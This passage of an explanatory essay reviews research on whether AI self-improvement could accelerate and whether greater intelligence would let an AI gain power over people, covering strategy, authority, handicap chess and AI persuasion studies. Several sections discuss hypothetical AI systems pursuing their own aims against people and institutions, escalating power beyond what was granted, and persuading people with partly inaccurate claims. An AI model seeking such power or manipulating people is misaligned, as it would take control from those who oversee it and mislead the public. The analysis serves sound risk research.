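The simple growth condition assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of research, however limited those researchers are. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

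Tadepalli's model separates efficiency, the amount of research a given computer can do on tasks that AI already handles, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can handle. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, as in Benjamin Jones's model of research. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the amount of AI labour doesn't grow. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns on both are above 1.

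Tadepalli estimated capability from measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR tracks the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how task lengths are distributed in METR's tests, each doubling would automate about 60% of the research work that people still do.

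| | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. The ranges involve a lot of judgement, so this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which could stop an explosion even if both returns exceeded 1. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. That suggests AI may learn to do most research tasks before it can do them efficiently enough to keep accelerating.

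In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or computers. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI software raises a model's score on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks by about 4.5 points. For AI's improvement of AI to sustain itself, those points would have to roughly double research productivity, or about 15% per point.

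The score of Anthropic's Claude models rose by 16 points between February 2025 and mid-2026. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive by about the end of that period. That is a 9% productivity gain per point, so a doubling of efficiency would raise productivity by about 47%, which is below the 100% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high, in which case the true figure would be even lower.

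Still, an average over that period may understate how useful the latest models are. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If each point on the index is becoming more valuable, the loop could become self-sustaining, though it wasn't when Cunningham and colleagues made their estimate.

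Progress could also speed up for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency. AI might perfect the software quickly, but the gain could never exceed a factor of two. If AI is good only at improvements of this kind, progress will come in spurts, each ending when the easy improvements run out.

### What would end an explosion?

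In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff imagined AI systems taking over the work of doubling computer speeds. If the first doubling takes two years, AI systems running on the faster computers need only one year for the next, then six months, and so on, so that computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that infinite speed requires the rounds to keep getting shorter without limit. If the length of a round, which Ord calls the "generation time", has any minimum, growth can be extremely fast but can't become infinite in a finite time.

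Each generation of AI very likely takes some minimum amount of time to produce. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every generation took at least three months and doubled efficiency, efficiency would grow at most 16-fold a year. Developers can shorten the time between generations by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but Ord expects the quickest kinds of improvement to run out soon if nothing else about the model changes.

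Ord therefore thinks a plausible explosion would have several phases. Growth would accelerate while AI replaced people and shortened each round, continue at a fast but steady rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and then taper off near some ceiling. That ceiling could be far below the greatest intelligence that physics allows, because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, or some weakness in the AI that started the process.

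He also cautions that many of these models describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because they track growth in the number of AI workers a computer can run. They probably understate the possible gains, since an AI could also work on becoming cleverer. But even an r well above 1 in such a model wouldn't show that AI could solve problems that an unlimited number of today's systems couldn't.

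### Rapid progress in AI, slow progress elsewhere

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that even fully automated AI research would not quickly produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. AI systems doing research inside a data centre would have to judge their progress by tests. The models they build could keep improving on the tests without becoming much better at curing Alzheimer's disease or running a large company.

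Reed thinks AI systems mostly get good at what they can practise. Programmers have left an enormous record of their actual work in the form of code. For most other jobs, the written record contains descriptions and advice, and Reed compares learning from these to learning chess from commentary instead of from games. For example, Claude writes well about the card game Dominion but isn't great at giving advice that helps players win. A data centre can't simulate everything it lacks, because some facts, such as whether customers will like a new product, don't exist until somebody offers it to them.

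The gap between tests and real work exists even in programming. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. In a field with fewer reliable checks, an AI that relied on its own grading could go wrong for much longer before anyone noticed.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for the same split in their model. "Narrow" capabilities help AI improve its own software, while "broad" ones determine what it adds to the economy, and narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones. The researchers expect such an acceleration to favour fields where answers are easy to check, such as software development, games and mathematics.

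The main objection is that AI researchers might invent a much better way of learning. Their systems could then be deployed knowing little about most jobs and learn them faster than any person. Reed doubts that they could perfect such a method without testing it on a wide range of real problems, but they wouldn't need to perfect it. They could train a system on some kinds of problem and see how quickly it learned others, using games, software and the scientific data that companies already have. Reed's argument is therefore more convincing about how soon better AI would transform other fields than about whether it could. Even a very fast learner would have to wait for slow results, such as those from drug trials.

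## Does greater intelligence bring power over others?

A drug trial takes just as long when a superintelligence runs it, but in a contest, an obstacle that slows both sides equally gives neither an advantage. Much of the worry about catastrophic risk from AI concerns a contest between a system pursuing its own aims and the people and institutions opposing it. The outcome would depend on how the system compares with its opponents, not on how close it comes to the best possible performance.

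A small absolute gain can therefore decide the outcome or leave it unchanged. A candidate trailing 49% to 51% wins if slightly more than 1% of voters switch to them, but one trailing 40% to 60% still loses if 5% switch. And if both campaigns hire equally good persuaders, their efforts may cancel out.

### Authority and trust

Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. A president, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Physicists don't run the world, and Patel suspects that extreme power correlates less with skill in abstract reasoning than with height. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people because they isolate and reward strategic reasoning. He accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, but doubts that training AI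 on tasks such as coding does much to produce them.

Patel thinks clever people make their societies powerful, even when they gain little themselves. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else, as successful firms ordinarily do, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. This outcome would be less dramatic, but not obviously safer for people who neither own nor work for those firms.

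The forum post *AI is not normal technology* replies that powerful people do use great intelligence. They hire physicists because they can't increase their own intelligence. The post argues that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, since a person also needs goals and courage. This only partly answers Patel, because the physicists still take orders from whoever hired them.

Other replies start from Yudkowsky's point that charm and political skill are also products of the brain. A reader of Patel's essay observes that human societies divide these abilities among different people, so that a brilliant physicist may be hopeless at politics while a politician may have little idea what physics makes possible. An AI could in principle understand both, and thousands of nearly identical copies could work together on the same goals. They would resemble an organisation more than a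 lone genius, and would have some of the cooperation that Patel says power requires. But the copies would be cooperating only with each other, and would still need voters, courts and banks to recognise their authority.

*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, another forum post, calls authority of this sort "keyholder" power. A billionaire can move a fortune because a bank has agreed to act on the billionaire's signature, and the bank won't accept a cleverer person's signature instead. The post describes intelligence as the ability to gain more power than anyone meant to grant. Voters may even avoid the cleverest candidate, because they can more easily check that a leader with simple principles will serve their interests.

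The post's author thinks a mind far superior to its rivals could make a sudden leap in power, but doubts that any individual has done so since people began allocating resources by granting each other privileges. Such leaps may also get harder as people put more of the world behind locks. The author suggests that in most situations, people gain power roughly in proportion to the power they already have.

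Established groups have a long head start. Suppose, hypothetically, that a group has 100 times an AI's resources and increases them by 5% a year. If greater intelligence lets the AI increase its own by 20% a year, it needs nearly 35 years to catch up. At 50% a year, it needs about 13, and the group could use that time to improve its own tools or restrict the AI.

The head start matters much less if people hand over power voluntarily. *AI is not normal technology* notes that some people already let AI answer their messages, and that the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use of Anthropic's leading model for "all lawful purposes". People can often withdraw authority they have granted, but only if they notice a problem in time and can still manage without the system.

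### Long plans in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that superior intelligence would bring only a small advantage in strategy. They expect AI to surpass people in much of engineering, hacking and science, where others can judge each piece of work on its own merits. But leaders of companies and countries need plans that take years to produce results, and over such periods the reactions of many people make events chaotic. Beyond some point, as with the weather, a sophisticated forecast does no better than a rule of thumb. An AI would then gain little from strategies too intricate for people to understand, which they call "three-dimensional chess".

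Barak and Edelman support this with the average test scores of Swedish men in different occupations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. They reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

These scores show whom voters and company boards choose, not who would do the job best. Medical schools select students by examination, but mayors don't have to pass one. Barak and Edelman answer that companies pay chief executives so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if it helped. But that assumes boards can tell which executives perform well, and Barak and Edelman say elsewhere in the essay that even evaluations of human chief executives tend to be controversial.

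A bigger weakness is that a good strategist doesn't have to predict events years ahead. Someone who can see only a week ahead can make a new plan every week. Suppose two sides meet in a series of equally important, independent contests, and one side has a 55% chance of winning each. That side has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 contests, and a better than 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. Small short-range advantages can therefore add up even when nobody can foresee the final outcome. They don't add up this way if a single early defeat can end the struggle.

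A reader of the essay objected that an AI has to find only one intricate strategy that works, whereas the title implies that none will. The logic is fair, but in a chaotic world the AI might not know in advance which strategy would work, and a failed attempt could alert its opponents.

Barak and Edelman's other main argument is that an AI acting alone would be competing with people who also use AI. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. Both firms can use AI for research and programming, so the first has an advantage only to the extent that an AI makes better executive decisions than the human does. An AI adviser can also explain a proposal, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, in terms that people can check. If nobody could explain a strategy, the board would have to trust the AI blindly.

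In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people acting with its help. *AI is not normal technology* objects that this claim is true by definition, because it credits every improvement in AI to the people using it. The important question is whether the person still contributes anything. In chess, teams of people and programs used to beat programs alone, but according to the post, the human partner became useless in about 2013.

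Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chess rewards speed in a way that most work does not. They also warn that a person who has to approve every AI decision may end up approving them without checking, or lose out to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits and automatic monitoring, which let people keep control without slowing everything down. So people with AI tools can match an AI acting alone only if their tools are comparable, they can trust those tools, and they can respond quickly enough.

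Part of the 2022 argument is also out of date. Barak and Edelman noted that training by trial and error had achieved little outside games, and that its signal weakens as tasks get longer because fewer attempts avoid every dead end. Since then, AI agents have worked for days on hard math problems. But those problems provide much faster and clearer feedback than running a country does, so the difficulty remains for plans that take years.

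### Playing without a queen

Chess players have long given weaker opponents a head start by removing some of their own pieces. Several people outside the main project have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, to play with such handicaps. The results show how far skill can make up for missing pieces.

In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman describes a contest in which Leela started without its queen and its opponents without one knight. Players usually count a queen as nine points, a knight as three and a full starting set as 39, so Leela had 30 points of material against 36. A strong player would normally resign in that position. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who won more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games.

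At first, each player had three minutes for the whole game, and Leela scored more than 86% over the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, and masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at that speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest players at fast chess, won the prize, with a score of 20 to 14. The runner-up lost 25 to 32, and only two others scored around 30% or more. Leela ran on a home computer and took one or two seconds per move. Kaufman estimates that it performed like a player with an international blitz (fast chess) rating of about 2580, while a grandmaster needs a rating of 2500 in slow chess.

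Larger handicaps show the limits of this advantage. When Leela starts without its queen and gets nothing in return, it roughly breaks even in blitz with players rated about 2350, who are strong but well below the elite. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess in their life describes beating Leela after nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. A superior player can gain more from a position that offers more options, and the commenter won by exchanging pieces until Leela had so few possible moves that it was easy to check each one.

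Leela's results also depend on how much time its opponents have to think. It performed more than 100 rating points better when they did not get an extra second per move, and Kaufman expects its results to worsen with each additional minute they get. According to an earlier post, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, the developers expected Leela to play at a level of about 2300 to 2500 without a rook, a smaller handicap, in games that gave people more time to think.

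Superior play can make up for missing pieces only if the opponent makes mistakes, and Leela trained against programs that imitate human players. A participant in the forum discussion *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* explains that Leela picks the "trickiest" move rather than the strongest and avoids exchanging pieces. This works very well against people but probably not against other chess programs. That supports Barak and Edelman's point about tools, since a grandmaster who could consult an ordinary chess program would almost certainly win. People can also learn to play better against Leela. Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day, and said that earlier practice against a similar version had helped.

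Chess leaves out much of what happens in real conflicts. Both players know the rules, see the whole board and know they are in a contest, and neither can call for reinforcements or recruit allies. Leela could practise playing from losing positions as often as its developers liked, whereas an AI in conflict with a government might get only one attempt. The handicap games do show that a large material advantage doesn't always outweigh a difference in skill, but we can't use them to work out how many "points" an army, a legal system or a majority of voters is worth.

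### One message or a whole conversation

If power depends on other people's trust, persuasion may be a more relevant skill than chess. Barak and Edelman doubt that superior intelligence helps much with persuasion, and give the example of trying to take a bone from a dog, where being smarter than the dog achieves little. The example is less reassuring than it seems, because people, unlike dogs, can follow an argument.

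Single written messages show steeply diminishing returns to model size. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 25,982 American adults for *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. Some read a message of about 200 words on a political issue, written by one of 24 language models or by a person, and a control group read nothing. A model of average size moved opinion by about 5.8 points on a 100-point scale, and no model clearly beat the human writers. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, did about as well as the leading models of the time, which the researchers assumed to have at least 300 billion.

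The best-fitting curve implied that a model with ten times as many parameters as the largest tested would gain less than one point, and one with a hundred times as many about 1.25. Small models often failed to write clearly or stay on the subject, while the largest already did both almost perfectly. The study therefore found something close to a ceiling for short messages from models of that kind. It varied model size rather than intelligence itself, and training also affects what a model of a given size can do.

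*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models for an average of nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than a message it had written in advance. Using ten times as much computing in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points to the shift in opinion. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, so the method of training mattered more than scale. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

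The most persuasive instruction was to use plenty of facts and evidence, which raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6 but often made the models less accurate. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its factual claims would be wrong.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues report that neither interactive exchanges nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The Science study, which found that conversation does help, was far larger, so it is better evidence, at least for the British issues it covered.

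### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert persuaders in live conversation, which neither of Hackenburg's 2025 studies did. Its four experiments involved 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The table shows how far each group moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

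| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They then made more factual claims, but their results improved so little that the change could be due to chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who started out opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

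The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The study is strong evidence that AI can be more persuasive than the best people in text conversations with strangers, but weak evidence that it reasons better about how to persuade them. The slowed-down AI still used a fact-based strategy, and another strategy might have suited short messages better.

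Changing an opinion is also different from changing what someone does. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 people, AI raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But the researchers found no sign that the conversations that changed opinions most also changed behaviour most. The strategy that was best for changing opinions did worse at changing behaviour than all eight strategies designed to do so.

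Hackenburg's 2026 study tested behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence, although the canvassers' firm had collected money for the charity for years.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they criticised an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity willingly. The same objection applies to giving £1 to Save the Children, so their prediction, as worded, still stands. But these results make their reason for it look much weaker. They thought that trained people were already near the limit of persuasion and that human slowness seldom matters. The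 debaters fell several points short of the AI, and slowness appears to explain the whole gap.

*AI is not normal technology* goes too far in the other direction by claiming that events are already falsifying the prediction. The post cites a study of debates with GPT-4 and cases in which people harmed themselves after talking to chatbots. The self-harm cases involve the kind of serious harm the prediction is about, but they include no comparison with trained human persuaders.

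Most of the measured effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Even 1.9 points might matter in a close contest, although points on an agreement scale don't translate directly into votes. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. Repeated conversations might keep the effect alive, but nobody tested that.

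The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to spend several minutes reading a stranger's arguments, and each conversation presented only one side. Outside a study, people can ignore a message, ask a friend or listen to an opponent. A politician's influence may depend on years of kept promises, and a doctor's on a long relationship with a patient. A 14-minute chat can't measure the effect of either. AI could also build relationships over months, so leaving out long relationships might overstate or understate its influence.

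The number of people an AI can reach may matter more than its skill at persuasion. A canvasser would need a whole career to hold 10,000 conversations, while an AI service with enough computers could hold that many at once. If every campaign could use the same systems, much of the advantage might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then shift to the companies that build the systems, which can decide what positions their models will argue for.
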